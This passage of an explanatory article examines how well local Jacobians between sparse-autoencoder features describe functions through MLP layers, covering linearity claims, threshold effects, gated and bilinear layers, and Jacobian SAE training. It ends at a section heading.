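# How well local Jacobians describe feature-to-feature functions through MLP layers

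## The function between two features, and three questions about it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally, step by step. Much of it concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. Every layer changes that vector. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each token's vector on its own.

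Researchers break these vectors into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "this text is in French". They usually describe how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it with a single number, a derivative computed on one input. That number describes some functions completely but is close to useless for others.

### The layer and the features on either side of it

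An MLP layer in its plain form consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

z = W₁x + b₁,  y = W₂φ(z) + b₂

where x is the vector entering the layer and y the vector leaving it. The matrix W₁ turns x into a longer vector z, with one entry for each neuron of the layer. The function φ then acts on each entry separately, which is what "pointwise" means, and W₂ mixes the results back into a vector of the original size. In Pythia, the family of small open models that Farnik and colleagues study, φ is the GELU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for very negative inputs and approaches the input itself for large positive ones. Without φ the two matrices would collapse into one, and a single table of numbers would describe the layer everywhere.

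A typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One suspected reason, discussed in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore learn a dictionary of features from data and study those instead of neurons. A feature, also called a latent, is one entry of the dictionary, with a fixed direction in activation space and an activation value on each token. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives the formula x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. The activation vector x is roughly a constant x₀ plus a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, where the weights fᵢ(x) are never negative and are mostly zero. The dictionary has far more directions than x has dimensions.

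The standard tool for learning such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds an activation vector from a few active features. Its encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a bias to get a raw score for every feature, then applies a nonlinearity that sets most scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its feature's direction, sums the results and adds another bias. The SAE is trained to make the rebuilt vector close to the original.

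Three nonlinearities are common in the encoder, and they matter here because each cuts off scores differently. Suppose five features have raw scores of 5, 3, 2.9, 0.4 and −1. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, leaving 5, 3, 2.9 and 0.4. JumpReLU leaves scores above a positive threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that each feature has its own learned threshold. If every threshold is 1, JumpReLU leaves 5, 3 and 2.9. TopK keeps only the k largest scores, so with k = 2 it leaves 5 and 3. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses TopK to control directly how many features are active.

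ReLU and JumpReLU differ both in where the cut-off lies and in how the output changes there. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that in a ReLU, one number determines both whether the feature is active and the point from which its activation is measured, so the output rises continuously from zero. A JumpReLU separates the two, so the output can jump from zero to a sizeable value as the score crosses the threshold. In TopK, the cut-off depends on the other features' scores. If the score of 3 in the example slips to 2.8, that feature drops to zero and the one at 2.9 becomes active, although its own score hasn't changed.

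### A response curve, and a table of slopes

Now put one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it. Upstream features are those of the dictionary before the layer, and downstream features are those of the dictionary after it. Farnik and colleagues train their two SAEs together, with an added penalty that favours few strong connections between them, but the construction works for any such pair. Start from the upstream activations on some token, decode them into a vector, run the MLP on that vector, and encode the output. The result is a function from upstream activations to downstream activations. (The MLP here receives the decoder's approximation of its input, so whatever part of the original vector the dictionary misses drops out.)

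This function has tens of thousands of inputs and as many outputs, too many to picture, so we look at one input and one output at a time. For an upstream feature j, a downstream feature i and a token, the context is the set of values that all the other upstream features take on that token. We hold the context fixed, vary the activation of feature j from zero up through the values it takes in real text, and plot the activation of feature i. This plot is the response curve from j to i in that context.

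The local slope is the derivative of the response curve at the activation that feature j actually had on the token. The Jacobian is the table of all these slopes, with a row for each downstream feature and a column for each upstream one. Farnik and colleagues take 32,000 features on each side as typical, which gives about a billion entries per token. With TopK on both sides, an entry can be nonzero only if each of its features is among the k active on its side, so k = 32 leaves at most 1,024 nonzero entries. The definition of the function makes all the other entries zero, so those zeros are not evidence that the two features are unrelated.

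The simplest shape a response curve might take is a straight line, perhaps with an intercept because other features also contribute. The tangent at any point then gives the whole line. A thresholded curve is flat at zero up to some cut-off and then rises in a straight line, either from zero, like a ReLU, or after a vertical jump, like a JumpReLU. The tangent has zero slope on the flat part, and on the rising part it gives the correct slope but doesn't show where the flat part begins.

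The remaining candidate is variation in slope between tokens, which is visible only when the curve for the same two features is drawn on several tokens. The line may be steep on one token, shallow on another and flat on a third, because other active features change how much feature j matters. Each curve could be perfectly straight, and measuring one of them, however carefully, would not reveal the slopes of the others.

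### What "the map is linear" can mean

A researcher who reports that the map between features is linear could be making any of three claims:

- Straightness: in one fixed context, the response curve is a straight line over the range of activations that occur.
- Constant slope: the slope from feature j to feature i is the same in every context.
- Additivity: the effect of changing several upstream features together equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

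The simple function y = a·b shows how much these can differ. Here a and b are the activations of two upstream features, and y is the activation of a downstream one. In an invented example, a could track the word "bank", b talk of rivers, and y the idea of a riverbank.

| Context | y at a = 0 | y at a = 1 | y at a = 2 | y at a = 3 | Slope in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
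| b = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| b = 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Every row is a straight line, so straightness holds. Constant slope fails because the slope in a equals b, which varies. Additivity also fails. At a = 1 and b = 2, y is 2. Raising only a to 3 adds 4, and raising only b to 5 adds 3. Raising both takes y to 15, a gain of 13, but the separate gains sum to only 7. On a token with b = 0, the slope in a is zero at every value of a, so anyone who looked only at that token would conclude that "bank" has no effect on "riverbank".

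Products of this kind are common. Farnik and colleagues note that most recent language models use gated MLPs, unlike the plain ones in their experiments. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the gated formula for Gemma, Google's family of open models: W_down(σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron's output is therefore the product σ(g)u, where g and u are the neuron's entries in W_g x and W_u x. If an upstream feature changes u but not g, the neuron's response to that feature is exactly linear, with a slope proportional to σ(g). Any other feature that changes g rescales that slope. If σ is the GELU, moving g from 3 to −3 reduces σ(g) from about 3 to almost zero.

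Constant slope and additivity are more closely related. If the slope in a were the same in every context and at every value of a, a given change in a would always have the same effect, and the effects of a and b would add. But researchers sample slopes at only some inputs, so they can find a constant slope in a function that isn't additive. For example, y = max(0, a + b − 1) behaves like a logical AND when a and b are each 0 or 1. Its slope in a is 1 wherever y is active, so a survey of active cases would find a constant slope. On a token with a = b = 1, however, removing a, b, or both lowers y from 1 to 0, so the separate effects sum to 2 even though the joint effect is only 1. The score before the ReLU, a + b − 1, is additive, so the failure of additivity comes entirely from the threshold.

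In y = a² + b, the effects of a and b add exactly, but the local slope in a differs from token to token because a itself differs. A spread of slopes across inputs therefore doesn't prove an interaction, meaning that one feature's effect depends on the value of another. To test for an interaction, a researcher has to change the context while holding a fixed.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* approaches additivity from inside the layer.

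The paper (2026) studies crosscoders, which are dictionaries that span several layers at once, and derives a measure of interaction between features at individual MLP neurons. For each neuron and data point, the dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the neuron. Its interaction with another feature is the error introduced by the other feature's presence, scaled by the average size of the activation vector after the layer. The measure is more sensitive than one that fixes a single dominant feature per neuron, because the dominant feature can change between data points.

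The three claims also need different experiments. Straightness can be tested by sweeping one feature on one token, the kind of sweep Farnik and colleagues run in their linearity test. Testing for constant slope requires measuring the same pair of features on many tokens, and testing additivity requires changing features jointly. As the table for a·b shows, a good result on the sweep doesn't show whether the slope is constant or the effects are additive.

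### One number per edge

This matters in practice for circuit graphs, which show which features influenced which on the way to a model's output. The most direct way to draw one is to intervene on every possible connection and record what happens. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) explain in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this scales poorly with model size, which led researchers to approximate the interventions with gradients. A gradient calculation covers many connections at once.

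Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for the MLP layers, and hold attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature times the derivative of the target's raw score with respect to that activation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for a model that handles images as well as text. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies an activation by a gradient, but uses neurons instead of dictionary features.

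Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them. Yang and colleagues delete edges whose weight falls below a small cut-off. Arora and colleagues keep only neurons whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the output they are explaining, 0.5% by default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) ranks nodes and edges by their total influence and keeps enough to cover 80% of node influence and 98% of edge influence. Pruning makes the graphs readable. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. But readers take a missing edge to mean "no connection", and the evidence for that is often a small derivative on one prompt.

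Farnik and colleagues write that a near-zero Jacobian entry strictly implies only that a small change in the upstream feature leaves the downstream feature unaffected. A large change might still matter. The large change researchers most often care about is ablation, which sets the upstream feature to zero as if its concept were absent. Multiplying the derivative by the upstream feature's activation predicts how much ablation would remove from the downstream feature, and the prediction is exact if the response curve is straight from the observed activation down to zero.

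The forecast can be badly wrong when the downstream feature has a threshold. Suppose the downstream feature uses a JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.1. The context alone gives it a raw score of 4, and an upstream feature with activation a adds 0.1a. On a token with a = 2.5, the raw score is 4.25, which is above the threshold, so the activation is also 4.25. The local slope is 0.1, so the forecast is that ablating the upstream feature will lower the activation by 0.25. But ablation lowers the raw score to 4, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops to 0. The true effect is seventeen times the forecast, and a pruning rule could easily have deleted this edge.

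The raw score did fall by exactly 0.25, so the slope correctly predicted the change in the raw score but not the change in the activation. It therefore has to be clear which of the two a claim about linearity concerns. Ameisen and colleagues use the raw score for their edge weights, which keeps the thresholds of target features out of the calculation. Someone who wants to know whether the downstream feature would have been active at all still has to apply the threshold.

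Ablation is also limited, because it compares two points on a response curve in a single context and doesn't show the curve's shape between them. For example, if the function is a·b and b = 0 on a token, ablating a changes nothing, as the slope predicts. Neither measurement shows that a affects the output when b is active.

To check their graphs against ablations, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score for pairs of features by adding up the paths between them in the graph. They compare this score with the relative change in the downstream feature when they ablate the upstream one in the underlying model. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 0.72. This is decent evidence that the graphs rank strong connections above weak ones, but weaker evidence about any single edge, since a minority of pairs could still have a small score and a large ablation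 effect.

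## What the algebra of an MLP layer predicts

The only nonlinear step between the upstream features and a downstream feature's raw score is the function φ inside the neurons. The upstream decoder and the MLP's two weight matrices are linear, and so is the downstream encoder until it applies its cut-off. We can therefore write down exactly the slope of a response curve and how fast that slope changes, and work out in advance when a single slope should be enough to describe the curve.

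### The slope as a sum over neurons

When an upstream feature's activation a rises by 1, the decoder adds one more copy of the feature's direction to the vector entering the layer, and W₁ turns that addition into a change vₗ in the input to each neuron l. W₂ and the encoder together turn each neuron's output into a contribution to a downstream feature's raw score, and uₗ is that contribution per unit of neuron l's output. Both vₗ and uₗ depend only on the weights of the model and the SAEs, so they are the same on every token.

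Let cₗ stand for everything that the context and the biases contribute to neuron l. The neuron's input zₗ and the raw score r are then

zₗ = cₗ + vₗa,  r(a) = Σ uₗφ(zₗ) + constant

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. By the chain rule, a small increase in a changes zₗ at the rate vₗ, the neuron's output at the rate φ'(zₗ)vₗ, and the raw score at the rate uₗφ'(zₗ)vₗ. Adding up the neurons gives the local slope from upstream feature j to downstream feature i:

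Jᵢⱼ = Σ uₗ φ'(zₗ) vₗ

This formula depends on the token only through φ'(zₗ), the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current input. The slope of the downstream feature's activation equals the slope of its raw score when the feature is active and is zero when it is inactive.

Farnik and colleagues derive the same result as a product of three matrices: the encoder times W₂, a diagonal matrix of the φ' values, and W₁ times the decoder. They keep only the rows and columns of active features, so the calculation takes little compute, whereas automatic differentiation would need k backward passes. With the formula, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on the smallest Pythia model they used took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely SAE features interact in toy language models, uses the formula unchanged.

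The formula also limits how much a slope can vary. For a GELU neuron, φ' is close to 0 for very negative inputs, 0.5 at zero and close to 1 for large positive inputs, with a minimum of about −0.13 and a maximum of about 1.13. The size of the slope between two features therefore can't exceed 1.13 × Σ|uₗvₗ| in any context. This limit is often loose because contributions from different neurons can cancel. But where it is tiny, the raw-score connection must be weak on every token, which a single local slope can't establish.

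### Curvature and the mixed derivative

Differentiating the slope once more with respect to a gives the curvature of the response curve:

∂²r/∂a² = Σ uₗ φ''(zₗ) vₗ²

Now add a second upstream feature, with activation b, which changes the input of neuron l by wₗ per unit. Differentiating the slope in a with respect to b gives the mixed derivative, the rate at which one feature changes the other's slope:

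∂²r/∂a∂b = Σ uₗ φ''(zₗ) vₗwₗ

The three claims about linearity correspond to these two quantities as follows.

| Claim about the raw score | What must be zero | Where it must be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Straightness | The curvature | Along the sweep of a, in one context |
| Constant slope | The curvature, and every mixed derivative that involves a | In all contexts that occur |
| Additivity | The mixed derivative of every pair of features | Over the whole range of the joint change |

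All three claims concern a range of activations, so a second derivative measured at one point can't establish any of them. For a change of size h, the error of the linear prediction is at most ½h² times the largest curvature along the way. When two activations change together, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle that the two changes span. For the product y = a·b, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so this integral is the rectangle's area. Raising a from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5 spans an area of 6, which is the difference between the joint gain of 13 and the separate gains' total of 7.

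Curvature and the mixed derivative contain the same φ'' values, but curvature multiplies them by vₗ², which is never negative, and the mixed derivative multiplies them by vₗwₗ, which can be. The curvature terms in a layer can therefore cancel while the interaction terms remain. Consider four GELU neurons with inputs a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a. Add the outputs of the first two and subtract the outputs of the last two. For small z, GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is about 0.8z², so the total is about 0.8(a + b)² − 0.8(a − b)², or 3.2ab. These four neurons approximately compute a multiple of the earlier product a·b, and each feature's response curve is nearly straight as long as the activations are small.

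How much a neuron contributes to either quantity depends on its input z. For the GELU, φ'' is about 0.8 at z = 0, crosses zero at z = ±1.41, reaches −0.11 at z = ±2 and then approaches zero. Bending and interaction therefore come mainly from neurons whose inputs are near zero on the given token. For the ReLU, φ'' is zero except at the kink, so each curve consists of straight pieces that join where some neuron switches on or off.

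### Why many neurons give a nearly straight curve

When a feature's influence is spread thinly over thousands of neurons, a rise in its activation moves each neuron only a short way along its own curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. In the formulas, the slope contains vₗ and the curvature contains vₗ². If a direction of length 1 is spread evenly over n neurons, each vₗ is 1/√n, so the curvature is smaller than the slope by a factor of about √n.

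In a simple example, n GELU neurons all have zero input when the upstream feature is off, and uₗ = vₗ = 1/√n for each neuron. Each neuron contributes 0.5/n to the slope at a = 0, so the slope is 0.5 for any n. When a rises to 2.5, the median activation in the experiments of Farnik and colleagues, extrapolating from this slope gives a change of 1.25 in the raw score. The true change is √n × GELU(2.5/√n).

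| Neurons (n) | True change between a = 0 and a = 2.5 | Forecast from the slope at a = 0 | Forecast from the slope at a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.25 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 10,000 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

With one neuron, the true change is nearly double the forecast made from zero. With 10,000 neurons, the two differ by about 2%.

The last column matters for ablation, which starts from the observed activation. There, the forecast is 4% too high for n = 1 and 16% too high for n = 100. The error is largest with a handful of neurons, reaching 29% with six. The forecast is close for a single neuron because an input of 2.5 puts it on the straight upper arm of the GELU, and that line, extended backwards, passes close to the origin. Spreading a feature over more neurons therefore reduces the error only once the change in each neuron's input is small compared with the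 bend of the GELU, which is a few units wide.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) gives a related explanation for why MLPs are often close to linear. It argues that the GELU is roughly the identity above 1 and roughly zero below −3, and that the remaining nonlinear effects average out over thousands of neurons by the law of large numbers. The identity approximation is somewhat loose at 1, where the GELU is 0.84. The averaging relies on a separate mechanism, cancellation between neurons. Near z = 0, φ'' and vₗ² are both positive, so each neuron's contribution to the curvature has the sign of uₗ. The contributions cancel if the uₗ have mixed signs, but if the uₗ are all positive, as in the table, the contributions add up and the curve straightens only because each vₗ is small.

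Balogh also points to the residual connection, which adds the MLP's input to its output. If the output is small compared with the input, the layer as a whole is nearly linear even when the MLP is not. This argument doesn't apply to the feature-to-feature functions that Farnik and colleagues study, because their downstream SAE is applied to the MLP's output before the addition.

### Large activations bring the bend back

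*Some additional SAE thoughts*, a post by an interpretability researcher, contains a good objection to the many-neurons argument. It starts from the worry that an MLP does its new computation through its nonlinearity, but SAE features seem to be spread over many neurons that each respond almost linearly, so it is unclear how these features could take part in that computation. The post compares a feature confined to one of 100 GELU neurons with a feature spread evenly over all of them. The spread feature's response was nearly a straight line, but multiplying its activation by 10, the square root of the number of neurons, recovered the shape of the original GELU.

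With n neurons, a step of 2.5√n moves each neuron by 2.5. For 100 neurons, that step is an activation of 25. Extrapolating from the slope at zero gives a change of 12.5, but the true change is 24.8, so the prediction is wrong by the same proportion as with one neuron. The proportional error therefore depends on vₗa, the distance the feature moves each neuron, rather than on the number of neurons alone.

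The post adds two limits on how far a layer can use this. First, large activations interfere with each other, because a feature that pushes many neurons away from the bend in their activation function leaves less nonlinearity for other features. Second, in the post's simulations, spreading features over more neurons allowed more directions that were nearly perpendicular, but fewer could be active at once before the nonlinear response faded.

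In the other limit, half of a feature's entries are positive and half negative, and the bends cancel. With GELU neurons at z = 0 and uₗ = vₗ = ±1/√n in equal numbers, the response is exactly a/2 at any activation, even with only two neurons, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. The author concludes that features should lean heavily towards one sign if the layer is to make new information available to later linear steps. If so, the connections where the layer computes something new may be among the least linear, and an average over all connections could hide them.

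The number of neurons involved in a typical connection is also uncertain. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control Llama 3.1 8B's choice of verb in subject–verb agreement. Their experiment covers one task across the whole model, so it doesn't count the neurons behind a connection between two SAE features. Still, it is a reason to measure how a given connection is spread across neurons rather than assume that thousands contribute.

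Even where the many-neurons argument works, it supports a nearly straight response curve within one context far better than it supports a constant slope across contexts, because the other active features can together move each neuron's input much further than one feature does. For the 100 neurons in the table, ten other features active at 2.5, each raising every neuron's input by 0.1 per unit, together move every input from 0 to 2.5. The first feature's slope at a = 0 then rises from 0.5 to 1.04, although varying that feature over its own range moves each input by only 0.25 and its response curve is close to straight in both contexts.

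This example is a deliberately hard case, because the ten features all push in the same direction. If the context pushes different neurons in unrelated directions, the slope is an average over many independent φ' values and barely changes. For 10,000 neurons with uₗvₗ = 1/10,000 and inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the slope averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005 across contexts. Flipping the sign of uₗvₗ for half of the neurons leaves the standard deviation the same but reduces the average slope to zero, so the slope changes sign from token to token. We should therefore expect strong connections, where uₗvₗ mostly has the same sign across neurons, to have steadier slopes than weak ones. Steadiness in practice has to be measured, because real neurons don't vary independently and LayerNorm, which rescales the vector before it reaches the MLP, adds another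 dependence on context.

### How a cut-off defeats the slope

The downstream cut-off can make the forecast wrong even when the raw score is perfectly straight, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 4.1. Farnik and colleagues class most of their measured curves as straight and most of the rest as thresholded, so this failure deserves as much attention as curvature.

A change much smaller than a full ablation can also make the local slope a poor predictor. Suppose the raw score is 2 + 0.02a and the downstream feature has a JumpReLU with a cut-off at 2.04. At a = 2.5 the raw score is 2.05, so the feature is active. If a falls to 1.5, the predicted change from the local slope is −0.02. The raw score does fall by 0.02, but that puts it at 2.03, below the cut-off, so the activation drops from 2.05 to zero, about a hundred times the predicted change. Measuring the curvature at a = 2.5 would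 not have helped, because the curvature is zero on both sides of the jump. Farnik and colleagues trace most of the large errors in their intervention experiment to jumps like this one.

The distance to the cut-off would have shown that the feature was close to switching off. At a = 2.5 the raw score is 0.01 above the cut-off, and it falls by 0.02 for each unit decrease in a, so the feature switches off once a has fallen by 0.5. When the raw score is a straight line in a, the slope, the raw score and the cut-off together determine the entire thresholded curve. Anyone who has computed the Jacobian has access to all three, so reporting the distance to the cut-off with the slope takes almost no extra work.

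With TopK, the cut-off depends on other features' scores, so it can move as a changes. For the same downstream feature, suppose the highest-scoring feature outside the top k has a raw score of 2.1 − 0.03a. At a = 2.5, the downstream feature scores 2.05 and the other scores 2.025, so the downstream feature is active. At a = 1.5, they score 2.03 and 2.055, so the other feature replaces it in the top k. The margin shrinks by 0.05 for each unit that a decreases, which is the difference between the two slopes. The Jacobian doesn't include the effect of other features' scores on the cut-off, because the derivative of TopK is 1 for a selected feature and 0 for all the others.

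A ReLU has no jump, but local derivatives can still miss the interaction it creates. Take y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3), a rough logical AND like the earlier one. At (2, 2), the output is 1 and the slope in a₁ is 1, which predicts that setting a₁ to zero will lower the output by 2. It actually falls by 1, because the output can't go below zero. At (0, 2), the input to the ReLU is −1 and the slope in a₁ is zero, but raising a₁ by 2 lifts the output to 1. A circuit graph based on local derivatives for a token with these activations would omit the edge from a₁.

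The mixed derivative is zero at both of these points, and everywhere else except on the line a₁ + a₂ = 3, where the ReLU has its kink. A sampled token will almost never fall exactly on that line, so computing second derivatives token by token would miss the interaction. To detect it, a researcher has to make a change large enough to cross the line.

The two cut-offs also produce errors in opposite directions. Applying a ReLU to a straight raw score gives a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. The tangent to a convex curve never lies above it, so slope times activation never understates what ablation will remove. A JumpReLU curve isn't convex, and near the jump the slope can greatly understate the loss. A small slope times activation is therefore a reasonable ground for pruning an active ReLU feature's edge when its raw score is straight, but a poor one for a JumpReLU feature's edge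 unless the margin is also large.

### Gated layers and frozen gates

Gated layers need a longer formula. *Dead Directions* (2026) names LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen as model families with SwiGLU layers, the gated type in which σ is the SiLU, a smooth function similar to the GELU. Neuron l again outputs a product, written here as σ(gₗ)hₗ because u now has another meaning. The gate gₗ and the other factor hₗ are both linear functions of the layer's input. An upstream feature can change both, by pₗ and qₗ per unit of activation. The product rule then gives two terms for each neuron:

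Jᵢⱼ = Σ uₗ [σ(gₗ)qₗ + σ'(gₗ)hₗpₗ]

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives the matrix version of this formula for the whole SwiGLU layer and uses it to study how small disturbances grow inside a language model. The first term is the effect already described, rescaled by the gate. The second term is the feature's effect on the gate itself, scaled by hₗ.

The second term allows a wider range of slopes than in a plain layer. In a plain GELU layer, each neuron's contribution lies between −0.13 and 1.13 times uₗvₗ. In a gated layer, hₗ has no such bounds and can take either sign. For example, suppose a SiLU neuron has u = p = 1 and g = 0, where σ is 0 and σ' is 0.5. It contributes 1.5 to the slope when h = 3, and −1.5 if other features move h to −3.

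The curvature of a gated response curve is

∂²r/∂a² = Σ uₗ [σ''(gₗ)hₗpₗ² + 2σ'(gₗ)pₗqₗ]

Each term still contains two small factors when the feature is thinly spread, so the many-neurons argument for straightness still applies if hₗ isn't too large. The algebra gives much less reason to expect a constant slope.

Products also cause double counting in circuit graphs. For y = a·b at a = 2 and b = 5, the output is 10, but multiplying each feature's activation by its gradient gives 10 for each feature, or 20 in total. Arora and colleagues avoid this with the "half rule", which divides the gradient by two wherever it passes through such a product. Each feature then receives 5, and the scores add up to the output. However, a score no longer predicts the effect of ablating its feature, since removing either feature alone would reduce the output from 10 to 0.

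In the same method, Arora and colleagues treat the sigmoid(z) factor in the SiLU, which is z times sigmoid(z), as a constant when they compute gradients. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this idea to a whole model by holding the nonlinear factors at their values on one input. Unlike the ordinary Jacobian, the resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduces the model's output on that input exactly.

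A linear approximation that reconstructs a neuron's output exactly can still mispredict the effect of removing a feature. Suppose the context sets a GELU neuron's input to −2 and an active feature raises it to 0. The GELU is z times Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so freezing Φ at z = 0 gives a slope of 0.5. Multiplying this slope by the input gives the correct output, 0. But the same slope predicts that removing the feature will lower the output by 1, when the actual drop is about 0.05. The ordinary derivative at z = 0 is also 0.5, so it gives the same wrong prediction.

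### Bilinear layers, where the algebra is complete

Leaving out σ produces a bilinear layer, which Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, describe as a gated layer whose nonlinear function is the identity. Few large models use it, but Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that it performs only slightly below SwiGLU in language modelling. Its attraction here is that nothing in the raw score needs approximating. Let Gₗ and Hₗ be what the context and biases contribute to the two factors, so that gₗ = Gₗ + pₗa and hₗ = Hₗ + qₗa. Multiplying out gives, up to a constant from the downstream encoder's bias,

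r(a) = Σ uₗGₗHₗ + a Σ uₗ(Gₗqₗ + Hₗpₗ) + a² Σ uₗpₗqₗ

Every raw-score curve is therefore exactly quadratic. The coefficient of a² contains only weights, so the curvature is the same in every context. Differentiating gives the slope:

∂r/∂a = Σ uₗ(Gₗqₗ + Hₗpₗ) + 2a Σ uₗpₗqₗ

Gₗ and Hₗ are linear in the other features' activations, so the slope is too, with an intercept that comes from the biases. Each of those features changes the slope by a fixed amount per unit of activation, equal to the mixed derivative.

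For example, a single neuron with g = b + 0.5a, h = 1 + 0.2a and u = 1 has a raw score of 0.1a² + 0.5a + 0.2ab + b, and its slope in a is 0.2a + 0.5 + 0.2b. At a = 2.5, the slope is 1 when b = 0 and 2 when b = 5. Multiplying the slope by a predicts that ablating a will lower the score by 2.5 and 5, but the true drops are 1.875 and 4.375. The error is 0.625 in both contexts because it equals half the curvature times a². Using the slope at a = 1.25, halfway to zero, would give both drops exactly, as it does for any quadratic.

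Plain networks can be close to quadratic too. Belrose and Rigg fitted quadratic functions to a small ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and these functions explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. Curvature and mixed derivatives may therefore capture most of what a plain MLP does, though a digit classifier is weak evidence about language models.

Pearce and colleagues rewrite the bilinear layer in terms of SAE features. Each downstream feature has a table B with one entry for every pair of upstream features, and its activation is the ReLU of Σ Bₐᵦsₐsᵦ, where sₐ and sᵦ are upstream activations. The diagonal entries give the curvature of the sum before the ReLU, and the off-diagonal entries give its mixed derivatives. The table is computed from the weights, so it applies in every context. The slope of the sum with respect to upstream feature α is 2 Σ Bₐᵦsᵦ, summed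 over β, which is linear in the upstream activations.

Their main example is a feature in a six-layer bilinear model trained on simple children's stories. It is active on negations such as "not" and "never", and it raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its largest table entries link features for negation with features that promote negative words like "bad". The entries that link either kind of feature with itself are close to zero, so the feature computes an AND of the two kinds. For example, when "bad" is a likely next word after "not", the feature pushes the model towards "good". With only these entries, its response to a "bad"-type feature is nearly a straight line whose slope is proportional to the negation feature's activation, so the slope is close to zero on tokens without negation.

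The same table shows how the layer builds the AND. Pearce and colleagues break the table into eigenvectors, which are directions in the input whose squared activations, each multiplied by a weight, add up to the raw score. One has a weight of 0.62 and another has a weight of −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both about equally, so the two terms roughly cancel. Adding negation makes the positive term larger than the negative one. Four GELU neurons used the same difference of squares to multiply a and b. The two eigenvectors alone give a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's true activation, or 0.76 on tokens where that feature is active.

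Pearce and colleagues picked this circuit by hand, but they also tested the approximation on many features in three bilinear language models. When a feature is active, the approximation with one eigenvector has an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and with two eigenvectors the correlation is above 0.75 for most features. To the extent that one eigenvector is enough, the raw score is proportional to a square such as (αa + βb)², with α and β fixed by the weights. Its mixed derivative is proportional to αβ, so any two upstream features that both contribute must interact.

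## Response curves and scatter plots from Jacobian SAEs

In a plain GELU layer, the algebra implies that response curves are nearly straight when many neurons share a connection, and that the local slope predicts poorly when a downstream feature is close to its cut-off. How often either happens in a trained model has to be measured, and Farnik and colleagues did so because their method treats a near-zero slope as a missing connection. That is only right if a large change in the upstream feature would also have little effect.

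### Two SAEs and a penalty on the slopes between them

To train their two TopK SAEs together, Farnik and colleagues minimise

error in rebuilding x + error in rebuilding y + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where the errors are mean squared errors and the sum runs over all the slopes on a token. Dividing by k² turns the sum into an average over the pairs in which both features are active. If λ is zero, the result is two ordinary SAEs. As λ grows, training increasingly favours dictionaries in which most slopes are close to zero. The language model's own weights stay fixed, so the penalty changes the directions in the dictionaries but leaves the layer's computation alone.

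A batch of 1,000 tokens, with 32,000 features on each side, has about a trillion slopes, but nearly all can be skipped. TopK in the downstream SAE gives every inactive downstream feature a zero derivative. Farnik and colleagues add another TopK step at the start of the function. It doesn't change the observed activations, since only k of them are nonzero, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive upstream feature zero. They argue that switching on one more feature would give k + 1 active features, which the upstream SAE could never produce. That leaves a k × k table of active pairs for each token, about a million times smaller than the full one. In real text, though, a feature that becomes active usually replaces another, and the table has no entry for that swap.

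During training, the MLP receives the original vector x. Feeding it the upstream SAE's reconstruction made training unstable, because every change to the upstream SAE then changed the downstream SAE's data. The linearity tests start from the upstream features and therefore use the reconstruction, so the MLP's inputs in the tests differ slightly from those in training.

The experiments cover Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, whose names give their approximate parameter counts. The SAEs were trained with k = 32 on 300 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Most of the main results come from layer 15 of Pythia-410m with λ = 0.5. At that setting, the slopes are far sparser than between ordinary SAEs, and the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions almost as well. Much larger penalties damage the reconstructions, nearly always those of the downstream SAE.

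### Sweeping one feature at a time

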